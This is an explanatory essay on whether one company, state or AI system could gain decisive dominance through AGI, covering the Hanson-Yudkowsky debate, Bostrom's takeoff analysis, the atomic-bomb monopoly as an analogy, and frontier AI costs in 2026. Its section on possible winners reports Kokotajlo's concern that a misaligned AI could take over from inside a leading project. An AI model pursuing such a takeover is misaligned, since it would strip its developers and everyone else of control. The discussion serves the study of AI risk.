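# Could one actor win the race to AGI? Barriers, diffusion and the routes to a single winner

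## What it would mean for one actor to win

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. There is no agreed test for whether a system is AGI, and some writers also discuss superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass people in every field. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are spending heavily to build such systems. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have long disagreed about how that competition could end. Several groups might reach AGI at roughly the same time, or one company, state or bloc might get so far ahead that nobody else could catch up.

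Frontier developers are organisations whose best models are at or near the best in the world. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. He describes a world dominated by the United States, which had forty notable models in 2024, and China, which had fifteen. Europe had three.

Modern AI models are built out of billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve. Anyone who has the file of finished weights and enough chips can run the model. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, measured in operations, chips or electrical power. It is physical, expensive and very unevenly distributed. Most AI work runs on chips called GPUs, and Segal puts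 the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75 percent in May 2025, with China second at 15 percent.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. It improves as researchers find better methods, so a follower can often match the leader's earlier capability with less compute than the leader used. How much less depends partly on diffusion, the spread of a technique or capability from one actor to others.

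### Three outcomes under one name

People who describe AGI as a winner-take-all race can mean at least three different things.

A market monopoly exists when one seller takes nearly all the revenue, whether or not others could build the product. Suppose most firms have written their software around one company's model. They may stay with it because switching is a nuisance, even if rival models are just as good. The company would be very rich, but it would have no ability that its competitors lack.

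An actor has a capability monopoly while it is the only one with an AI system of a given strength. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an example from cryptography. Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers knew two of its central ideas from the early 1970s, and academics discovered the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. The government group held its monopoly for several years without cornering a market or ruling anyone. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 is a more famous example.

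Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. An actor can have one without either kind of monopoly. For example, two governments might run copies of the same stolen model. Neither sells anything or has a better AI, but one has twenty times as many chips, as well as the factories to turn designs into weapons. Bostrom's definition covers "technological and other advantages", so that government's lead in chips and factories would qualify.

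Conversely, Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, that the copies of one AI could together achieve more than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, if different parties control the copies. She considers this the usual outcome for new technologies. Even an actor that had the advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to try to use it, or might try and fail, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reassessment of his own argument.

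*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND paper, uses its title phrase for a related idea, a regime in which economic feedback makes a lead grow until the follower cannot restore the balance. The term describes the direction in which two economies are moving, and it applies even if neither side can conquer the other. However, a rival that falls permanently behind would have reason to worry about conquest later.

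### Barriers and leads

An entry barrier is a cost or scarcity that keeps outsiders from competing. A lead is the distance between those already competing. Writers on AI often mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. If a competitive model cost a hundred billion dollars, perhaps five companies in the world could pay for it. The barrier would protect those five from everyone else but not from each other.

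Segal's essay argues that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union may never catch up if AI continues to require colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly. This argument concerns the gap between the AI powers and the rest. It leaves open whether the United States would pull away from China, or OpenAI from Google. A large lead can also arise where barriers are very low. Bostrom could not rule out that a small team, or even one person, might supply the last missing idea after others had published most of the groundwork.

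There are two ways to measure a lead. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability lead is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at the same moment. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them keeps growing, but the second car is always three seconds behind. A reader who learns that a rival is "six months behind" can therefore infer little about how much stronger the leader is without also knowing how fast both are moving.

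### Who the winner could be

A market monopoly would almost certainly belong to a company, since companies sell AI. They also pay for most of it. According to Segal, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. He regards the leading laboratories as geopolitical actors that could, for instance, cut off a weaker state's access to models or compute during a tax dispute. But companies are still subject to government power. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

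A state is the natural candidate for military dominance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case in which the United States races to build superintelligence because it expects a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that the same expectation makes the race extremely dangerous, since it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy at home. The winner could also be an alliance. Kokotajlo treats a coalition that pools its research as another project, and so as another possible winner.

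Bostrom adds that the people who build a system and the people who decide what happens to it may be different groups of very different sizes. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Its scientists and engineers designed the first atomic bombs, but the army controlled the scientists, and an elected government directed the army. A private laboratory that reached AGI first could likewise find that others control what it built.

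The winner might also be an AI system. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo worries mainly that an AI whose goals differ from those of its makers will take over from inside the leading project. He does not expect a human group to try it. Bostrom gives a reason to think an AI might keep a lead better than a firm could. Firms leak secrets because employees have their own interests, and a competitor can hire or bribe them. The parts of an AI system need not have separate interests, so a competitor may find no disgruntled insider to recruit.

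A single winner can seem more or less plausible depending on which of these actors one has in mind. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who doubts that one company could outrun the world, told Kokotajlo that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war handily. The two disagree here more about politics than about technology. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that a company might capture a government even though it could never defeat one.

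### Two starting positions

Much of the present argument goes back to late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the matter in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" means an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent.

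Hanson, reasoning from the economics of innovation, imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries at once. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that the team didn't take over any industry because effective tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users.

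He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor will be ahead of the others. Gaps widen when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when past wins make the next win easier. They narrow when information leaks and when competitors need inputs from one another. The best competitor also tends to lead the second best by more when there are fewer competitors. By keeping competitors out, a high barrier could therefore make a large lead more likely without favouring anyone in particular.

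Yudkowsky agreed that computing had never given one country the kind of sudden military supremacy that the atomic bomb did. He thought AI would be different because a system that did its own research and made its own equipment could use each improvement to make the next one faster. Engelbart had to buy his chips from Intel, so his better software did nothing to improve them. To illustrate, Yudkowsky supposed that several states are racing to run working copies of human brains on computers, and one gets there a day early. If its machines run the copies at ten thousand times human speed, the copies get about a year of working time every hour, which they spend making themselves faster still. A one-day lead might then be decisive. He did not offer this as a forecast, and he accepted that the scenario fails if computers are still slow when the first such copies arrive.

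He then asked how much sharing would help. In some fields nobody pulls ahead even if everyone keeps secrets, while in others a group can win by hoarding its discoveries unless groups trade them. Yudkowsky believed AI was a third kind of field, in which one discovery could put its owner too far ahead to catch even after years of honest exchange. Hanson replied that any technology looks winner-take-all once people expect others to treat it that way, and that he had yet to see an argument that applied specifically to AI. Both men were thinking of hand-written programs or copied brains, neither of which frontier developers build today. This weakens their specific scenarios, but affects their broader disagreement less.

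Bostrom's contribution in *Superintelligence* was to compare two lengths of time. One is the takeoff, his word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to strongly superhuman AI. The other is the usual gap between rival projects. For six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important, he estimated how long the runner-up took to follow:

| Technology | Approximate gap |
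|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will ever have an overwhelming lead. If it lasts months, either result is possible. Bostrom's six cases are a small sample, and all of them were large hardware projects. He thought big software projects might be a closer match for AI, but found their lags hard to measure.

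He also noticed that two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still be far apart in capability. Suppose the whole transition takes a year and the leader starts six months early. Progress is slow for nine months, until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it do. The last three months are an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, but the follower does not start its explosion until month fifteen. The follower is still six months behind, but by then the leader may be far enough ahead in capability to shut it down.

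A project in that position could go on to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic or a dictatorship would qualify, but so would a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton could therefore come about by agreement, without anyone winning a race.

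The opposing position is that progress will be continuous and shared. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post that retells the 2008 debate, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual AI revolution, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies and each one helps with the next. Christiano expects something similar, but ten to a hundred times faster. On this view, innovations spread through trade, imitation and theft, and coalitions form against anyone who gets too far ahead. Kokotajlo has argued that one project could still win in such a world, though he later found a serious mistake in his reasoning. He also points out a less comforting side of the historical comparison, which is that the industrial powers shared their technology widely enough to keep each other in check but still divided most of the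 world among themselves.

Christiano's case rests largely on size. A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technology is enormously better. In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Budgets have grown a great deal since 2014, and the required jump shrinks in proportion. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need about a hundredfold jump, which is still very large but less outlandish.

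Christiano agrees with Bostrom that a very fast change in AI capability would probably produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. But he doubts the change will be that fast, and if it isn't, he sees little reason to expect AI to spread differently from the way technologies normally do.

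## What kept the atomic bomb in one country, and for how long

The atomic bomb is the most common historical comparison for a technology race with a single winner. The United States had a capability monopoly for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Other countries needed money, industrial plants, know-how and a large secret workforce to build a bomb, and some of these requirements held them back more than others.

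### Money and plant

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. The Congressional Research Service (2009) puts the total over five fiscal years at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In its most expensive year, the project took 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of the country's economic output. That was a lot for one weapon, but little compared with the rest of the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* estimates that, in 1996 dollars, the bomb cost $20 billion up to August 1945, while tanks cost $64 billion.

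A great power could find such a sum if it believed the bomb would work, but in 1941 that was hard to believe. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis describes how Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, collected reports from three committees of the National Academy of Sciences before he asked President Roosevelt for a full-scale effort. Roosevelt gave his first approval in October 1941, fourteen months before anyone achieved a nuclear chain reaction. The Americans thought they were racing the Germans, but, as Dennis notes, the Germans were not racing them. Germany had decided against a project of this kind at about the time Roosevelt gave his approval.

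The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, shows where the money went:

| Part of the project | Spending to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
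| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water plants | $64 million | 3% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford cost so much because bomb material is extremely hard to make. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that can. The two are chemically almost identical, so a factory has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. One plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, turned the uranium into a gas and pumped it repeatedly through fine barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through a little faster. Another, Y-12, used magnets to bend the paths of charged uranium atoms, because the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. These two plants took more than half of the budget.

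Hanford made plutonium, an element that barely exists in nature. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemical plants extract from the intensely radioactive fuel. The project paid for several of these routes at once, and for backups. It spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite, which slowed the neutrons in Hanford's reactors, turned out to be a poor choice.

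Nearly three-quarters of the total went to building plants rather than operating them. Wellerstein concludes that the United States was building a system for producing weapons more than three individual bombs. He thinks this also explains the German failure. German scientists made mistakes but were not very far behind in their understanding, whereas German industry never came close to producing the fissile material. Even the American plants were slow at first. According to Dennis, a year of operation yielded only enough uranium-235 for the Hiroshima bomb, and a second uranium bomb would not have been ready before January 1946.

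### People and secrecy

The plants also needed an enormous workforce. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a once-secret personnel report to put the peak at 125,310 contractor employees in June 1944. Turnover was high, and construction at Hanford lost about a fifth of its workers every month. Allowing for this, he estimates that around half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or about one American in 250. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at any one time.

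Most of these people did not know what they were making. The army divided the work so that each person learned only what their job required. Some construction workers died in building accidents without learning that they were part of an atomic project.

This system didn't keep the secret from the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. Soviet intelligence learned of the Western bomb research as early as September 1941, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article in which Mackenzie and Spinardi summarise their research. In June 1945, before the Americans had tested the plutonium bomb, Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of it and a sketch with measurements. Fuchs was a German refugee physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission. The physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass also passed on information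 from Los Alamos.

The Soviet Union therefore had the design a month before the first explosion, and it still needed four more years.

### How the monopoly ended

Soviet physicists had run a small wartime project, but the full effort began only in 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb design, decided with a few trusted colleagues to copy the American plutonium bomb because that was safer than relying on their own design. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how they still had to create an atomic industry, obtain high-quality equipment and train the staff. Khariton later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work, since his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people in all, a share of the population similar to the American one.

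The United States had also published a good deal itself in the Smyth Report, an official account released in August 1945. The report explained the physics of the bomb and the general methods of making its fissile material. Wellerstein thinks it focused on physics because physicists around the world already knew most of the physics involved. It left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the details of how the plants were built.

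Together, Fuchs and the Smyth Report gave the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. The Soviets also knew that a bomb was possible. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them a year or two, a large part of a four-year programme. But they still had to obtain uranium ore, get a reactor working and build their plants in a country that the war had devastated.

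MacKenzie's chronology of the first five nuclear powers allows a rough comparison:

| Country | Bomb programme began | First test | Years behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 7 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 15 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 19 |

The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States, mostly because it started three years later. Its programme took only about a year longer than the American one. France was fifteen years behind the United States, but its programme took just five years. The length of the American monopoly is a weaker guide than it seems to how long a determined rival needs, because much of it reflects when other governments decided to try and how much they could spare after a ruinous war.

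### Was know-how a barrier?

Designing the bomb was harder than many of the physicists expected, even though Los Alamos received only 4 percent of the money. MacKenzie reports that Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

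Most of the difficulties were practical. The original plan was to fire one piece of bomb material into another with a gun. The laboratory expected to get the gun from the military, but no existing gun was both fast enough and small enough to fit in a bomber, so it had to design one. In 1944 the laboratory found that plutonium from reactors released stray neutrons at a much higher rate than the tiny samples it had studied earlier. In a gun, these neutrons would start the chain reaction too soon and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun in July 1944, a year before the first test.

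The alternative was implosion, in which a shell of high explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium from all sides. It works only if the pressure is almost perfectly even. The staff had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, make dozens of detonators fire at almost the same instant, and find crucibles that could hold molten plutonium. For weeks a group of women, mostly scientists' wives, did the arithmetic for a mathematical model of implosion on hand-operated calculators.

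*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier to building the bomb. Unlike explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, tacit knowledge is learned by doing. Someone can ride a bicycle, for example, without being able to explain how. If weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, a country that has the blueprints still has to repeat much of the original learning. The paper also claims that if all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons.

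More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and afterwards they compiled a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the plutonium bomb. Unlike the Soviets, the British had people who had seen the work done, but none of them knew how to make the crucibles, and the explosive castings kept shrinking unevenly. Planners first expected all atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff, but by early 1952 there were over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. The project took five years, and the bomb it produced differed significantly from the original, partly because the British wanted to finish assembling it in flight.

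*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes an experiment that seems to suggest the opposite. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, the second American weapons laboratory, wanted to know whether a small nation could design a bomb without any secret information. In 1964 it gave the task to two new physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and Robert Selden joined them the following year. All three had recently finished doctorates in subjects such as beta decay and liquid helium, and had no training in weapons design.

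The physicists could read only unclassified literature. They could specify experiments and computations, which laboratory staff carried out using unclassified techniques. An overseeing committee answered their questions but never volunteered information, and it required all communication to be in writing to prevent hints such as "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The team submitted its design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent on the write-up. Nobody built the bomb, but the laboratory told the physicists to assume that a test had taken place and gave them the results. The laboratory declared the experiment a success, though the government has withheld the details of the design.

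The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the experiment left out most of what MacKenzie and Spinardi consider difficult. Its ground rules excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of uranium or plutonium, so the three physicists never had to cast an explosive or melt any plutonium. They also worked two decades after Hiroshima, in a well-equipped American laboratory. The experiment shows that secrecy no longer protected the basic design by the mid-1960s, but it is much weaker evidence of how long a new nuclear power would need to turn a design into a weapon.

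The case for tacit knowledge also has weak points. The Soviet and British projects had to produce their own plutonium, so their slowness does not show how long a lack of bomb-making skills would have delayed them if they had already had the material. MacKenzie acknowledges that the overseas programmes' first tests all seem to have succeeded, and that this counts against a strong version of the argument. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, did fail, even though cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new material, uranium hydride, instead of copying a design that worked.

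In a fairer test, a country would get both the blueprints and the material. Something like this may have happened in 1982, when China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, though he is relying on news reports. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it. Mackenzie and Spinardi also conceded in their newspaper article that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

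Know-how looks like a real but secondary barrier. A rival could acquire much of it while still building its plants, so the time spent learning did not necessarily add to the delay in full. The barrier also seems to weaken with time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine.

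### Four years without domination

The American monopoly never became a decisive strategic advantage, partly because there were very few bombs. The United States had made four by the end of August 1945 and had exploded three of them. The project then slowed. More than 10,000 people left in September 1945, and employment kept falling until late 1946 while Congress debated who should control atomic energy. Monthly spending fell from a peak of $111 million in August 1944 to $12 million in July 1946.

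Declassified figures put the American stockpile at about nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. These weapons could have destroyed cities, but they probably could not have forced a country as large as the Soviet Union to surrender, and they could not have occupied it. The arsenal started to grow quickly only near the end of the monopoly.

The United States also had limited means of delivering its bombs. Missiles could not yet carry them, so the air force depended on specially modified B-29 bombers, which needed overseas bases to reach Soviet targets. It had modified 46 by September 1945, according to Brookings. The bombers then had to survive the flight, while the Soviet army was already within reach of western Europe.

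The United States would also have had to want to dominate, which meant threatening or starting another war, against a recent ally, just after the worst war in history. No American government chose to do this. An actor with fewer scruples, or one that expected its monopoly to end on a known date, might have behaved differently. The episode shows that a country can lose its monopoly on a powerful weapon without having used it to gain lasting control, but it is a single case, and we can infer little from it about what a different government would have done with a thousand bombs.

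### Does the comparison hold for AI?

People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually mean that one government could reach AGI much sooner by spending heavily. Whether this would work depends on how much researchers already understand. In their 2020 conference paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas ask how anyone could tell that AGI was only one large engineering project away.

Levin and Maas's answer relies on the "surface area" of a problem, meaning how easily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 percent of its economic output on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to solve. By 1942 scientists knew they had to enrich uranium, work the metals and shape the explosives, and from then on more money could speed up the work.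 Levin and Maas call a period like this, when the main theory exists and the remaining work is engineering, a "runway."

They consider three possibilities for AGI. The field might still be approaching its runway, which in 2020 they thought most likely. It might already be on it, if scaling up existing kinds of systems is enough. Or there might be no runway, because a final idea that costs almost nothing to apply suddenly makes AGI possible with existing equipment. In that case a giant project would have little advantage, and the result would be closer to Bostrom's scenario, in which a small team supplies the last missing piece.

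Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a runway has appeared:

- Researchers have a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI if they solved them all.
- They can estimate how performance improves with more computing power, data and other inputs.
- Progress depends more on equipment that money can buy than on rare insights.
- Several approaches to each bottleneck are available, so one failure does not stop the work.
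- Experiments give quick results.
- Laboratories and governments behave as though they have seen an opportunity, for instance by suddenly raising far more money.

Their own assessment relied heavily on the last sign. In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget, and they reasoned that rich technology companies would be investing far more if AGI were within reach. They also assumed that a true sprint, taking the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project, would cost about $80 billion a year, effectively more than private companies could afford. That assumption looks dated, because American private investment in AI had already passed that sum by 2024. By their own test the runway now seems closer than it did, though this spending is spread across many firms and products, and investors can be wrong. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million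 a year between 1983 and 1993 on a programme with similar ambitions, and it badly misjudged how much remained to be discovered.

The paper's main concern is that states might start sprinting to AGI as soon as they believed in a runway, even if the science was uncertain, because each would reason that its rival could sprint too. A mistaken belief in a runway could therefore set off a race as easily as a correct one.

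The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that the bomb project succeeded because of an unusual set of circumstances. The basic science was complete before it started. The task was narrow, and after the first test everyone could see that it had worked. Refugees from Europe had brought many of the best physicists to America, where the war put them under one authority. The government provided almost unlimited money, and fear of a Nazi bomb made the work urgent. They thought none of this was true of AI, which has no agreed theory of intelligence or test for AGI. They compared AI instead to the electrical grid, which began in the private sector, grew piece by piece and gradually became part of everything else.

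Levin and Maas accept that AI research is more open than wartime physics was and that its science is less mature, but reply that both could change. Some of Martin and Halina's points have already weakened, most clearly the one about money. Others still hold, including that AI's leading experts work for competing companies rather than a single project and that there is no agreed test for success. The history of Los Alamos also complicates Martin and Halina's second point, because the laboratory had a clear goal and still had to abandon its plutonium gun and start again a year before the Trinity test.

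Another difference is that a nuclear explosion has a threshold, whereas AI improves by degrees. A country has no bomb unless it can bring enough material together fast enough, and in 1948 the Soviet Union had nothing nearly as good as one. An AI company that is slightly behind has a slightly worse system, which can do most of the same work. A lead in AI would resemble the bomb monopoly only if some level of ability suddenly made a very large difference.

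AI is also much easier to copy than the bomb was. Fuchs could pass on a description of the bomb but not the plutonium, and every additional bomb needed fresh material. A thief who obtains a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. Chips are a physical bottleneck, much as uranium and plutonium were, but they can be reused for many purposes. A stolen model would also spare the thief most of the learning that slowed the Soviet and British teams, at least until the thief wanted to build a better one.

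Finally, AI companies can fund part of their development by selling each generation of models while they build the next, and the prospect of revenue attracts investors to the second and third competitors as well as the first. The Manhattan Project had nothing to sell, so it needed a government willing to spend on a weapon that might not work, and in 1942 only one government made that commitment on a large scale. The United States got much of its lead over the Soviet Union by starting three years earlier. No frontier developer has that kind of head start today, because its main rivals are already in the race.

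## What the frontier costs and how many can pay

Staying in the race costs a leading developer tens of billions of dollars a year. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares on the stock market. OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially, so outsiders know less about its spending this year.

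### One developer's bill

Anthropic's operating costs came to $34.5 billion between January and September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Compute and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion. The rest included salaries, shares for employees, marketing and fees to the companies that resell Claude. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, partly because it bought $5 billion of capacity on short contracts, which cost more than long ones. If the fourth quarter is as expensive as the third, the year's total will be about $52 billion.

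Most of the compute goes into developing models and running them inside the company. The work of answering users, known as inference, takes a smaller share. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives this breakdown for the first half of the year:

| Use of compute | January–June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | 66% |
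| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion | 7% |

The training runs that produce finished models are only a small part of research spending. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but its research compute spending still grew to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Newspaper figures for "the cost of training" a model can therefore leave out most of the cost of developing it.

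Electricity is a modest part of the cost of computing. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The electricity to run them at full power for a year would cost about $1.3 billion at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, close to what American factories pay. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, a sum that already includes electricity, and it plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

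Anthropic's staff is small for a company of its size. It had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The Manhattan Project employed more than twenty times as many at its peak, but it also built its own factories, while Anthropic leaves most construction and manufacturing to its suppliers.

The Manhattan Project cost roughly $34 billion in today's money over five years. Anthropic is on course to spend about 50 percent more than that in one year. Relative to the economy, its spending is smaller, at about 0.16 percent of American output, compared with 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year.

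The whole industry is far bigger than the Manhattan Project by either measure. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3 percent of American output, although some of the money goes to other countries. The technology giants leading the build-out have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and it now consumes most of their operating profits.

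### Who puts up the money

Developers have to order compute years before they know how many customers they will have. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, more than twice its likely compute bill for 2026. Anthropic must make many of these payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if he misjudged the growth rate by one year, "then you go bankrupt" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

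Customers now pay most of the cost of frontier AI. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss of $1.3 billion. OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in 2025, with $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, according to leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Investors and lenders pay for expansion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 listing, the most of any stock-market debut, and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). In some deals, a specially created company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another worth $63 billion.

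Some of the largest investors are also suppliers and rivals. Google has put about $23 billion into Anthropic and Amazon about $18 billion. Both rent it chips, resell Claude to their cloud customers and offer competing models. Grogan (2026) objects in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that the money in such arrangements is circular. A cloud company invests in a developer, the developer spends the money on that company's chips, and the spending helps justify a higher valuation in the next round. An ordinary investor would press the developer to save on compute, but an investor that also sells compute has less reason to.

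If Grogan is right, part of the cost of the frontier comes from how companies finance it, and that cost could fall if investors became stricter. Grogan's argument also implies that a few cloud companies have a lot of influence over how many independent developers can stay in the race. So far they have used that influence to support several developers. Google's large investment in Anthropic suggests that it isn't sure its own laboratory will soon leave everyone else behind, though it may be hedging.

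### Could anyone corner the supply?

A company could also get ahead by controlling something its rivals need. AI depends on several inputs that only a few firms can supply.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. In theory it could keep them for itself or sell them to only one customer, but it would give up a great deal of business. Epoch AI notes that four or five customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024. Some of them already design their own chips. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, mainly thanks to its own TPU chips. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so no single designer could easily shut it down.

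Manufacturing is more concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. A very rich buyer could try to book most of TSMC's production years ahead, but TSMC has good reason to avoid depending on one customer. TSMC's factories rely on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. ASML gains from having several customers, and it does not make chips or AI models itself. A war over Taiwan would hurt every developer that relies on TSMC, although those with the most chips already installed would suffer least.

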